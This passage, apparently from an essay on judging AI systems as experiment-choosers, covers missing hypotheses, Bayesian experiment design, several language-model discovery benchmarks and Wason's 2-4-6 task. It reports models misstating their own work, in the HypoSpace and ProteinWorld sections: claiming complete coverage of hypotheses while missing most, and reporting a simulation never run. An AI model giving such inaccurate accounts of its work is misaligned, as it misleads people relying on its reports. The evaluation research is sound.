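Instead of asking whether a system deserves the credit, an examiner can record who supplied each part. The contributions list in Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* already does something like this. It credits Adam with "automated experimentation", and people with the AI software, the bioinformatics, the statistics and the original idea. A fuller ledger for the three projects might look like this:

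| | 2004 task | Adam, 2009 | Chalmers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the hypotheses | people | people | people |
| Background knowledge | people | people | people |
| Hypotheses | logic program | sequence search | pattern search and regression |
| Predictions | rule written by people | rule written by people | regression |
| Choice of experiment | cost-minimising program | fixed rule | GPT-4o for the plan, fixed rule for the control |
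| Running the experiment | robot with human help | robot | robot with human help |

Only the program in the 2004 column chose between experiments by comparing the predictions of rival hypotheses, and those predictions came from a rule that people wrote. The language model appears in one cell, for a task that didn't require it to list rival hypotheses.

An examiner can turn this record of who supplied what into a test by changing one of the inputs and seeing who has to adjust. If a person has to rewrite the model before the system chooses experiments well again, that person deserves most of the credit for the new choice.

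The examiner could change the model. Suppose an invented organism makes indole first, turns it into anthranilate, and turns that into tryptophan. Under H1 the first enzyme is again missing, under H2 the middle one, and under H3 the last. Indole now rescues only H1, while anthranilate rescues H1 and H2, which swaps the two columns of the prediction table. With the original priors, testing indole now gives an expected 1 bit of information, and testing anthranilate gives 0.81. A system working from memory will still choose anthranilate. However, the examiner has to make the prices equal, because at the real prices starting with anthranilate is still cheaper.

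Another test is to list the same hypothesis twice. Suppose H1, H2 and H3 are equally probable. Anthranilate and indole are then equally informative, and anthranilate is the better choice because it is cheaper. Now add a fourth entry, "the strain lacks tryptophan synthase", which is H3 in different words. A system that treats the entries as four equally probable rivals will calculate 1 bit of information for indole and 0.81 for anthranilate. If it chooses by information alone, it will pay 19 times as much because of the duplicate. A system that understands the entries will merge the two before calculating. In a harder version, the hypotheses are different but no available compound can separate them, as with the middle enzymes in 2004. The system should then say so and ask for another kind of experiment.

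Redundant genes create a related problem. If two genes code for enzymes that do the same job, deleting one may change nothing, and the informative experiment may be to delete both. According to *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, earlier logic programs left such pairs out because including them made the sets of hypotheses and experiments too large. The paper's own method includes them in a model of a whole metabolism.

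An examiner can also add a new rival hypothesis. Suppose earlier work has ruled out everything except H3 and a new hypothesis that the strain lacks an enzyme from before the pathway branches towards phenylalanine and tyrosine. If the medium contains none of the three amino acids, adding tryptophan alone will let an H3 strain grow, but not a strain with the earlier defect. Neither strain will grow on indole or anthranilate. Tryptophan, which didn't discriminate between the original hypotheses, is now the only one of the three nutrients that discriminates between the remaining two.

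The 2004 program could pass this version without editing, because its model covered the whole pathway. But if the new rival hypothesis were that the gene controls other enzymes, as the supposed glutaminase gene does, somebody would first have to add control mechanisms to the model. A geneticist could start working out the predictions of that hypothesis after hearing it stated in one sentence.

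## Noticing that the right hypothesis is missing

A new rival hypothesis is easy to work with once somebody has stated it. Under H4, the early defect from the last example, a strain can't make tryptophan, phenylalanine or tyrosine, so no single nutrient restores growth.

Suppose H4 is true, but a system considers only H1, H2 and H3. It adds anthranilate, gets no growth and rules out H1. It then adds indole, gets no growth and rules out H2. With perfect readings, Bayes' rule now gives H3 a probability of 1, even though H3 is false. Adding tryptophan would have exposed the error, but H1, H2 and H3 all predict the same result for that test. It was therefore worth 0 bits, and a system that maximises information had no reason to run it.

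Now list H4 with a prior of 10 percent and scale the others down to 45, 22.5 and 22.5. Growth on tryptophan has a probability of 0.9, and with perfect readings the gain is the entropy of the result:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The same calculation after each failure gives these gains in bits:

| | Probability of H4 | Anthranilate | Indole | Tryptophan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
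| Before any test | 10% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| After no growth on anthranilate | 18% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| After no growth on indole too | 31% | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

The system still starts with anthranilate and indole, but it now also tests tryptophan if the strain grows on neither. Growth on either one would exclude H4 and make the third test unnecessary. With the original three hypotheses and priors, the strain fails on both a quarter of the time, so the extra test adds only about 13 to the average cost of 105.

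### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Duhem worried about missing hypotheses as well as auxiliary assumptions. Light may be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration, he wrote, but "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this worry from Duhem to the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who called it the problem of unconceived alternatives.

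Stanford thinks the problem arises whenever some rival theory fits the evidence collected so far, even if a later experiment could separate the two. It doesn't depend on earlier philosophers' attempts to prove that every theory has a rival with exactly the same predictions, which he finds unconvincing. He expects such rivals because of the history of science. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the physics of today, and the evidence available under each theory also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. His detailed cases include Charles Darwin's and August Weismann's theories of heredity. He argues that the scientists in such cases had failed to think of the later theory, rather than considering and dismissing it. Since this has happened in nearly every field, he concludes that it is probably happening now.

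Stanford concedes that history gives only fallible evidence. Philip Kitcher had answered the earlier worry about identical predictions by saying he would need to see an actual rival before losing confidence in a theory. At a 2007 symposium on Stanford's book, Anjan Chakravartty argued that a more selective realism, on which we believe only some parts of a theory, may escape the problem. Both replies are most persuasive for theories that many people have tried hard to replace, and much less so for a list of three hypotheses that a language model has just written.

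### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised a similar objection to inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. That hypothesis may be only the best of a bad lot. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, adapts one of van Fraassen's own examples. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. They haven't thought of a mouse, so even the best of the three, the prank, is very improbable.

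Peter Lipton replied that people can always compare a hypothesis with its negation, and one of the two must be true. Dellsén answered that a bare negation usually explains nothing. For example, "The strain does not lack the last enzyme" can't fill a row in a prediction table because it doesn't imply what will grow.

Lipton also argued that the objection is self-defeating. Those who raise it accept that scientists are good at ranking theories. But good ranking requires mostly true background theories, and scientists arrived at those by the same process of proposing and ranking, so they must be good at proposing true theories too. According to Dellsén, "good at ranking" has two senses in this argument. Geologists who preferred fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's drifting ones ranked the theories correctly by the evidence they had, but not by closeness to the truth. Those who raise the objection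 accept only that scientists are good at ranking by evidence, which doesn't require true background theories.

A third reply, from Jonah Schupbach, is that bad input is not a flaw in the form of inference that uses it. Dellsén's counterexample is the mouse case, where the premise that the prank is the best available explanation is true but the conclusion is improbable. I think Schupbach's distinction between an inference and its input is still useful for an examiner.

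Drawing up a list of hypotheses and choosing from it are separate skills. A system given a bad list by someone else has failed only if it had the means to notice that the right hypothesis was missing.

Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) allows the inference only to someone who has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so the inference comes late in an inquiry. H4 would be easily available to a geneticist, since the branch point is on any map of the pathway, but an explanation involving a kind of enzyme unknown to biology would not be.

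### A row for everything else

A Bayesian can add a last row to the table for "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all. It keeps the listed hypotheses from using up all the probability, which they should not do if the list may be incomplete. The statistician G. A. Barnard had insisted in a discussion published in 1962 that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

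The row for "something else" is hard to fill in because, unlike H4, it makes no definite predictions. If this catch-all has a prior of 10 percent, the tryptophan test is expected to yield 0.47 bits if the strain would certainly fail to grow under "something else", 0.19 bits if it would be equally likely to grow or not, and 0 bits if it would certainly grow. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the question of the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science.

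Salmon avoids this problem by comparing only theories that somebody has stated. The catch-all cancels out in the ratio of two posteriors, which leaves the odds formula used to compare H2 with H3. But the ratio doesn't show whether either theory is any good, as Salmon's own example from astronomy illustrates. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Copernicus's system predicted and Ptolemy's excluded. Anyone comparing only those two systems would have chosen Copernicus's. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth, predicted the phases equally well. It also explained more easily why nobody could see the shift in the stars that a moving earth would cause. Tycho's system was false too, but leaving it out would have made the evidence for Copernicus's look stronger than it was.

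Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all but give it a set of possible likelihoods instead of a single one. When somebody thinks of a new theory, it moves out of the catch-all into its own row, and the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. The scaling of H1, H2 and H3 to 45, 22.5 and 22.5 follows that rule. The rule makes room for H4 but doesn't help a system think of it.

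### Results that no listed hypothesis predicts

Suppose the system does run the tryptophan test, twice, and the plate shows no growth both times. If readings are wrong 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, this result has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under each of H1, H2 and H3. Their posteriors therefore don't change, and a system that checks only those will not detect a problem. The low probability of the result under all three hypotheses is the warning that the right one may be missing.

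Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who considers two hypotheses about a kitchen. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20 percent if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five come up positive. This result multiplies the odds in favour of carelessness by 3.2 million, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only about once in 3,000 visits. She starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, a possibility that neither hypothesis included.

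A result suggests that the right hypothesis is missing if some other hypothesis would make it much more probable. Low probability alone isn't a reliable sign, because any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. Two failed tryptophan tests have a probability of 0.81 under H4, 81 times their probability under H1, H2 or H3. If H4 had a prior probability of 10 percent, these results would raise it to 90 percent.

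*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a rule for when to reject a whole set of hypotheses. Before each reading, the system records the probability that some alternative account gives to each possible result. It multiplies together the probabilities of the results that occur, then divides by the highest product that any single hypothesis in the set gives for the same results. If the ratio reaches a threshold fixed in advance, the system rejects the set. For a 5 percent overall risk of rejecting an adequate set, the threshold at the first stage is 40. One failed tryptophan test gives a ratio of 9, and two give 81.

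They also prove that choosing experiments for information about the listed hypotheses can keep a program from ever discovering that the right one is missing. In their example, the hypotheses predict different results for one experiment and the same wrong result for another. A greedy program repeats the first experiment and never runs the second. Agreement among the hypotheses therefore isn't evidence that they are right, and sometimes the best experiment to run is one on which they all agree.

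### Hidden structure in invented worlds

The yeast system could have checked its list against a textbook. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes that option by using invented physics. In each of its 22 simulated worlds, particles move under an unusual law. Some worlds have a force that changes with time, and others have invisible particles. A language model gets up to 16 rounds to release test particles and study their noisy paths. It then submits an explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, it needs a normalised error below 10 percent for the program and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for the explanation, which another language model grades against a human-written rubric.

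Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 11 models, passed 26 percent of the time on a single attempt. It passed half the worlds at least once in five attempts, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.5. None of the other nine passed more than two worlds. The top two models both did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones.

Most failures came in worlds where something was hidden. In one world, ten invisible particles pulled on the visible ones, but neither leading model proposed them in any run. Opus instead proposed that the visible particles pulled harder, while GPT-5.5 proposed a spring-like force towards the centre or prescribed orbits for the background particles. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration near the particles 6.7 times too large for its model and blamed noise and chaotic motion. This is the same mistake as blaming a failed tryptophan test on the plate reader.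 In another world, the particles had three different hidden strengths, but the two models assumed a single strength in all ten of their combined runs.

Wiemann and colleagues had Opus assign a main cause to each of 50 failed runs by the two models. The most common cause, in 15 runs, was that the model never considered the right kind of law. Nine runs, eight of them by Opus, failed mainly because the model didn't design experiments that discriminate between hypotheses. The counts are rough because Opus was judging its own runs as well as the other model's.

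Stronger models have since done better on a similar task. In *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), agents study 80 simulated systems without being told how many hidden quantities there are or what form the equations take. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven models solved more than 24. In 55 percent of all failed investigations, the correct equations passed when software fitted them to the data the agent had already collected. Those agents had run informative enough experiments but lacked the right hypothesis.

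Noticing a hidden quantity was easier than describing it. In many of these worlds, an agent can request a direct reading of each hidden quantity, and it can count them because a request beyond the last one returns nothing. On 18 worlds with hidden quantities, 69 of the 162 investigations ended with the right number. Only eight of those 69 solved the world, about the same rate as the 11 of 93 that ended with a wrong number. Agents also made the opposite mistake. Some systems had extra channels that carried only noise or a copy of another signal, and 115 of 127 final models included predictions for at least one of them, despite a warning in the instructions that some channels might be uninformative.

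### Taking the right answer off the list

A more direct test is to remove the true hypothesis and check whether the system reports that something is missing. Ma and colleagues did this with a program trained to propose a change to its hypothesis set together with an experiment that would show whether the change is needed. In 200 simulated worlds whose true mechanism the program could not express, it reported that its library was insufficient in 88 percent and settled on a false model in 5.5 percent. A version that chose changes and experiments separately detected the gap in 70 percent. The first program also made few unnecessary revisions, changing only 1.9 percent of hypothesis sets that were already adequate, compared with 6.8 percent for a cruder rule that revised whenever the fit looked poor.

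For language models, the closest evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that accuracy fell from about 63 to 28.5 percent when "none of the above" replaced the correct answers. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answer from mathematics questions and let models abstain. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. The nine models still picked a wrong option between 9.9 and 52.2 percent of the time.

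Some of those errors could come from not knowing the mathematics, so Kim and Jung also looked at only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time before the deletion. The rate was still 10 percent for GPT-5 and 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference for the six models they tested. Telling the models that there might be no valid option helped much more, cutting Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31 to 9 percent, so a test that includes this warning is easier. A missing answer is also easier to notice in mathematics than in the yeast example, because a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't there, while nobody can work out from the list alone that the yeast has an early defect.

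### Whether AI lengthens the list

One remedy is to ask for more hypotheses, which language models produce quickly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes breadth as their main strength, because they can combine distant literatures. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a review of faulty models in physics, predicts that AI will help soonest by going through ways a physics model could be wrong that people rarely check. It also warns that the same system can produce a hundred plausible explanations for any anomaly, leaving people to sort through them.

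A long list of hypotheses can still omit a whole class of them. *HypoSpace* (2025) gave models one observation and asked for all the logical formulas that fit it. GPT-4o found nine of the 40 and claimed to have covered the possibilities systematically. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also stopped with many missing. All three favoured short formulas, although most of the valid ones were longer. These are models from 2025, but the result shows why a model's claim that its list is complete deserves little weight.

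*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) keeps sampling hypotheses until the mix of mechanisms stops changing. A stable mix shows that the model has stopped proposing new mechanisms, which may happen long before it has covered the possible ones. A prompt in *LLM-IDEA* (2026) tells the model to attack its hypothesis with the strongest alternative it can construct, and not to stop at the obvious law while the remaining errors show a pattern. The second instruction is safer because it depends on the data.

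None of these studies measured which hypotheses scientists consider after using AI. AI could widen the range for a geneticist who had forgotten the branch point, but it could also narrow the range across a field if every laboratory asks the same model and gets the same short list.

### Scoring doubt

Any list of hypotheses might be incomplete, so a system could object to every list and never be proved wrong. An examiner can guard against this by giving the system the same list, H1 to H3, for two strains, one that lacks the last enzyme and one with the early defect. Always answering H3 or always objecting would get only one of the two right. Neither strain grows on anthranilate or indole, so a system has to run the tryptophan test to get both right, except by luck.

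Under Kim and Jung's scoring, the system that always answers H3 would get 3 points, the one that always objects would get 0, and the one that checks would get 4. Checking would therefore earn only one point more than always answering H3. If a justified objection also earned 4 points and an unjustified one lost 1, the first two systems would get 3 each and the third would get 8.

The examiner could instead ask for the probability that the true hypothesis is missing and apply the Brier score. Suppose one list in ten omits the true hypothesis. A system that always reports 90 percent has an average penalty of 0.73, and one that always reports 10 percent has 0.09. Only a system that can tell incomplete lists from complete ones will do much better than 0.09. Penalizing each experiment discourages further checks once the tryptophan plate has shown growth.

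Davey's condition suggests that the examiner should remove a hypothesis easily available to an expert, like H4, since a system's failure to think of something no biologist has conceived is little evidence about its understanding. An objection should earn full marks only if the system also points to a result that the listed hypotheses make improbable, or proposes a test that could produce one. After two failures on tryptophan, for example, the system could propose adding tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine together, which should allow a strain with the early defect to grow but not a dead one.

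## How language models choose experiments in simulated worlds

An examiner can remove the true hypothesis from a list only if someone knows which one it is. Most tests of how language models choose experiments therefore use simulated worlds, where a program generates the results from a known law. The reaction-mechanism benchmark and DiscoverPhysics work this way, as do games in which a player must discover a hidden rule. The examiner can also compute the expected information gain of every available experiment and compare the model's choice with the best one. If the world uses invented names and numbers, the model can't have learned the answer from a textbook.

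### Models choosing on their own

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from ten models that scientists use, such as growth curves for sea mammals and the spread of a disease. In one world, a simulated participant chooses between money now and more money later. A reward R that arrives after D days is worth R/(1 + kD) to the participant today, and the agent has to estimate k, which measures how impatient the participant is. Suppose the agent offers 50 dollars now or 100 in ten days. The two are worth the same if k is 0.1, so the participant's choice shows whether k is probably above or below 0.1. Offering 1 dollar now or 100 tomorrow would reveal almost nothing, because nearly everyone would wait.

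The agent reads its goal in ordinary language and picks every experiment itself. One score measures the expected information gain of its experiments, calculated from the true model. Another measures how well a second language model, which has seen none of the experiments, can make predictions from the agent's short explanation of what it found. This is close to the condition Krenn and colleagues proposed, that a system should be able to pass on its understanding, except that here the recipient is also a machine.

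Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four smaller open models. All struggled to design experiments and to find the right model, though the larger ones did better. Letting a language model write and fit statistical programs to guide its experiments did not reliably help. The information mark measures only what an experiment would reveal about unknown numbers, such as k, inside the true model, so an agent that sensibly ran an experiment to separate two rival formulas could get a low mark.

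### Taking the calculation away from the model

One response to such failures is to leave the model its knowledge and give the arithmetic to a program. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did this for twenty questions, the game in which a player has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question is an experiment, and each thing the answer might be is a hypothesis. Before every question, their system goes through four steps:

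1. The language model lists things that fit the answers so far and checks each one against every earlier answer. A program drops those that fail and treats the rest as equally probable.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the model gives the probability of a "yes".
4. A program calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

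The third step fills in a prediction table. Suppose earlier answers have established that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with these figures, in bits:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the man were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the nineteenth century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
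| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer about metal, like a coin toss, would be almost as hard to predict for someone who knew who the man was.

On average, the system identified the target 37.4 percentage points more often than the same models did when simply asked for the next question. In over half of the set-ups, the success rate more than doubled. The researchers used a program to track and weigh the hypotheses because even GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too early. A good question from this system is therefore evidence of the model's knowledge of people or animals, but much weaker evidence of its ability to weigh hypotheses.

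### Giving the calculation back

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues asked whether newer models still need this help. In their ProteinWorld test, software invents new proteins for every world, with names such as Xylocorein and Nebulase. Each world has eight proteins and six experiments. In the simple version, the model receives the average and spread of every property for every protein, and an experiment reveals one property of an unknown protein. After each result, the model states the probability that the unknown protein is each of the eight.

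A program, not the language model, picks each experiment by calculating the expected information gain from the probabilities the model has stated. The researchers compared each model with an exact Bayesian agent, which chooses experiments in the same way but updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Any lasting difference between the two therefore comes from the model's stated probabilities. There are only six experiments and six turns, so an agent that never repeats an experiment runs all of them, whatever order it chooses. The final score therefore depends more on interpreting results correctly than on choosing experiments well.

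A smaller world with four equally probable proteins shows how to interpret a result. An experiment gives a value of −1.47. The proteins' averages and spreads give a probability density at that value of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 97 percent. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave 64 percent when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it worked through the densities one by one and got 97 percent.

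Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested ended at least 30 percentage points behind the exact agent in both ProteinWorld and twenty questions. The better models often ranked the right protein first but gave it the wrong probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes, and the models wrote thousands of words rechecking answers that were already correct.

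In the hard version, the properties depend on one another through curved functions, and no formula gives the probability of a result. The usual method is to simulate many random examples of each protein and measure how well they fit. The table shows the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave after two experiments in a four-protein world.

| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
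|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.27 |

When Gemini could only reason, it set the problem up correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but then reported the output of a simulation it could not run. When told not to simulate, it replaced some of the varying properties with their averages and gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42 percent chance of being right. Under Bayes' rule, no later result can raise a probability of zero, and a program choosing experiments from these probabilities would stop testing either protein. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and matched the exact agent over the full set of hard worlds.

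The clearest test of a model's own choices used the game twenty questions. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it with three recent open models. They then gave the same models a single prompt that described the whole procedure: list up to ten animals that are still possible, think of up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each, and ask the best. With reasoning, the models did as well with this prompt as with the external program, and better at some stages of the game. The models made the final choice themselves, but the prompt told them what to maximise and how, so the result shows that they could follow the procedure but not that they would have devised it.

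Handing the work to a program also has a drawback that this comparison avoids. The program gets each probability from a separate call, and the answers can contradict each other. When given forecasting questions one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026 at 80 percent, and the chance that it would close below $140 at 90 percent. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because any close below $140 is also below $150. Such contradictions appeared in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of question, but in only a tenth of them for Gemini when it answered related questions in one conversation.

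### Models that write the hypotheses

ProteinWorld supplies the hypotheses, and in twenty questions the hypotheses are familiar animals. In two other systems, the language model writes equations that could be the hidden law. *LLM-AutoSciLab* describes the first system and a benchmark called ActiveSciBench. In 57 of the benchmark's tasks, the system has to find the formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction. It can set seven conditions, including temperature and acidity, but isn't told which ones matter. In another 45 tasks, it has to work out which genes switch which others on or off.

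The main language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes a leading equation, some alternatives, and ranges of conditions where an experiment might separate them. A program then scores individual points in those ranges by how much the equations disagree:

Δ(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)

where f₁(x) to f_K(x) are the speeds that the K equations predict under conditions x. This is close to the criterion that Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965, and it takes no account of how probable each equation is. In the yeast example, if growth counts as 10 units and no growth as 1, the score is 0.47 for both anthranilate and indole and 0 for tryptophan. The score would rule out the useless experiment but could not identify the better of the other two, even though H1 is twice as probable as either rival.

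Replacing this way of choosing experiments substantially lowered performance on all the benchmarks. The hypotheses mattered too. A comparison program also chose experiments where its equations disagreed, but it took those equations from a fixed list of laws written by people. It recovered the right form of the law in 78 percent of the easy enzyme tasks, compared with 56 percent for LLM-AutoSciLab, but in none of the hard ones, where LLM-AutoSciLab succeeded in 43 percent. Language models without the rest of the system failed to recover the right form at any level of difficulty. They tended to offer a standard textbook formula instead of testing which conditions mattered.

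These results are weaker because the system can use a score that no laboratory could provide, a candidate's error measured against the true law. *LLM-AutoSciLab* says that the memory passed to the model can include this error, and that the system keeps an earlier candidate as its final answer if that candidate's error was clearly lower.

The second system is the Model Discovery Agent, which Murphy published in August 2026 and in which the language model only proposes the equations. To choose an experiment, its program looks for the conditions x that maximise

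V(x) = Σ pᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²

where pᵢ is the current probability of equation i and f̄(x) is the average prediction, weighted by those probabilities. Counting growth as 1 and no growth as 0, anthranilate scores 0.25 and indole 0.19, which is the right order.

Murphy measured the effects of the choice of experiments and the language model's equations separately. On twelve of the enzyme tasks, choosing experiments by V cut the prediction error to about a third of the error from random experiments. Across all 57 tasks, adding the language model's equations to a list of nine textbook laws raised the share of runs that passed after 15 experiments by 33 percentage points. The language model helped by supplying hypotheses missing from the list, since every run passed with or without it on the nine tasks whose true law was already listed.

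After 25 experiments, the agent passed 78 percent of runs and LLM-AutoSciLab passed 16 percent, this time without access to the true law. A run can pass without finding the right law, because passing requires only accurate predictions under new conditions. In one passing run, the agent's formula was the true law multiplied by three factors that don't belong in it.

These studies divide the work as follows:

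| | ProteinWorld | BED-LLM | LLM-AutoSciLab | Model Discovery Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | supplied | language model | language model | nine supplied, the rest from the language model |
| Predictions | supplied model | language model | program, from the equations | program, from the equations |
| Probabilities of the hypotheses | language model | equal for all that survive | not used in the choice | program |
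| Experiments considered | supplied | language model | language model suggests ranges | program searches the full range |
| Final choice | program | program | program | program |

A program makes the final choice in every column. Murphy also let a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, pick its own experiments in the enzyme tasks and then predict new results without fitting any equations. Its predictions were slightly better than when it worked from the agent's experiments. Those experiments were good at separating explicit equations, which the language model was not using. Which experiment is most informative depends partly on how the person or program reading the result can use it.

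The models of early 2025 had struggled on BoxingGym. Murphy reports later results for seven of its ten worlds, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the language model. The Model Discovery Agent and a rebuilt version of the earlier statistical agent both solved the world about choosing between money now and money later almost perfectly. The Model Discovery Agent's errors in predicting the spread of a disease were smaller by orders of magnitude. But experiments chosen for the information they would give did no better than random ones at locating hidden sources of a signal. In a world of six students and six exam questions, both agents' predictions got worse as they received more data. Murphy did not use the explanation score because its results varied too much from run to run.

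### Statistics and subject matter

Matching an exact Bayesian agent is an achievement, and it is part of what a scientist has to be able to do. A geneticist who gave a noisy reading too much weight would drop the right hypothesis and then plan the next experiment around the wrong ones. Gemini's simulation also comes close to what de Regt means by using a theory, since it had to work out what an unfamiliar model implied. But every correct answer in ProteinWorld would stay the same if the eight proteins were renamed A to H. Because the names are invented, neither recall nor knowledge of proteins helps. A model that does well there has shown that it can apply statistics competently to a description someone else wrote, which is like picking the best column from the yeast table.

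Twenty questions requires knowledge, such as which animals swim, but the exact agent in this game takes its probabilities from the model's own answers. A model that wrongly believed that no mammal lays eggs could update perfectly on that belief and match the agent, yet rule out the platypus on learning that the animal lays eggs. Agreement with the agent therefore shows only that a model's beliefs are consistent.

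An examiner could separate the two skills by setting the yeast problem in three forms. The first gives the finished prediction table, with invented names for the nutrients, and tests only the statistics. The second gives the real names but no table, so it requires biology, though a system could pass by remembering a design. The third describes an invented pathway in words, with invented names and no table. A system can't pass this form with memory or arithmetic alone, because it must work out all nine table entries before it can calculate anything.

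## Testing to confirm instead of to discriminate

A system can work out a whole prediction table and still use only the row for its favourite hypothesis, like the experimenter who favours H2 and adds tryptophan. People often make this mistake. Psychologists call it confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The best-known experiment on it is a game with three numbers, which researchers have recently adapted for language models.

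### The 2-4-6 task

The game comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each one fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

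Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced anything. This is the complete game of a 19-year-old in her first year:

| Triples she tried | Fits the rule? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | yes, all four | start anywhere and add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | yes, both | the middle number is the average of the others |
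| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | yes, both | neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
| 12 8 4 | no | add the same number each time |
| 1 4 9 | yes | any three numbers in order of magnitude (correct) |

Her first four triples all went up in twos. She could have tried a thousand more like them and heard "yes" every time, because any triple that goes up in twos also goes up. The first triple she tried with unequal steps was 1, 4, 9.

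The six students who were right first time had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong. They had also tried more triples that conflicted with their own stated reasons, with an average ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. But a conflicting triple doesn't always help. Wason points out that 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", as "increasing by two" predicts, so the answer doesn't rule out that hypothesis.

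### When a positive test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias was something less damaging. People mostly run positive tests, meaning that they try cases their current guess says will fit the rule. They run few negative tests, which are cases the guess says will not fit. Preferring positive tests isn't the same as avoiding refutation, because a positive test can refute some wrong guesses. Which ones depends on how the guess is related to the true rule. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two":

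| True rule | The guess is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasing numbers | too narrow | no | yes: 2 4 7 fits |
| consecutive even numbers | too broad | yes: 1 3 5 does not fit | no |
| three even numbers | partly right | yes: 1 3 5 does not fit | yes: 4 6 2 fits |
| decreasing numbers | entirely wrong | yes, every time | yes: 7 4 2 fits |
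| increasing by two | correct | no | no |

(The fourth case can't arise in Wason's game, because 2, 4, 6 has to fit both the guess and the rule.)

The yeast example contains the first two cases. According to H2, tryptophan and indole restore growth and anthranilate doesn't. If H1 is true, that list of nutrients is too short, and only adding anthranilate, a negative test of H2, can reveal the mistake. If H3 is true, the list is too long, and only adding indole, a positive test, can reveal it. A geneticist who favours H2 would need to run both tests.

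Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often more likely to refute a wrong guess when the property being predicted is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 100 stars out of 1,000 have planets, and a hypothesis picks out 100 stars, 60 of them correctly. Checking one of the stars it picks out has a 40 percent chance of refuting it. Checking one of the other 900 has only about a 4 percent chance, because just 40 of them have planets. Wason designed his game so that the usual guess covers only a small subset of the triples that fit the rule, which makes the game unfavourable to positive tests.

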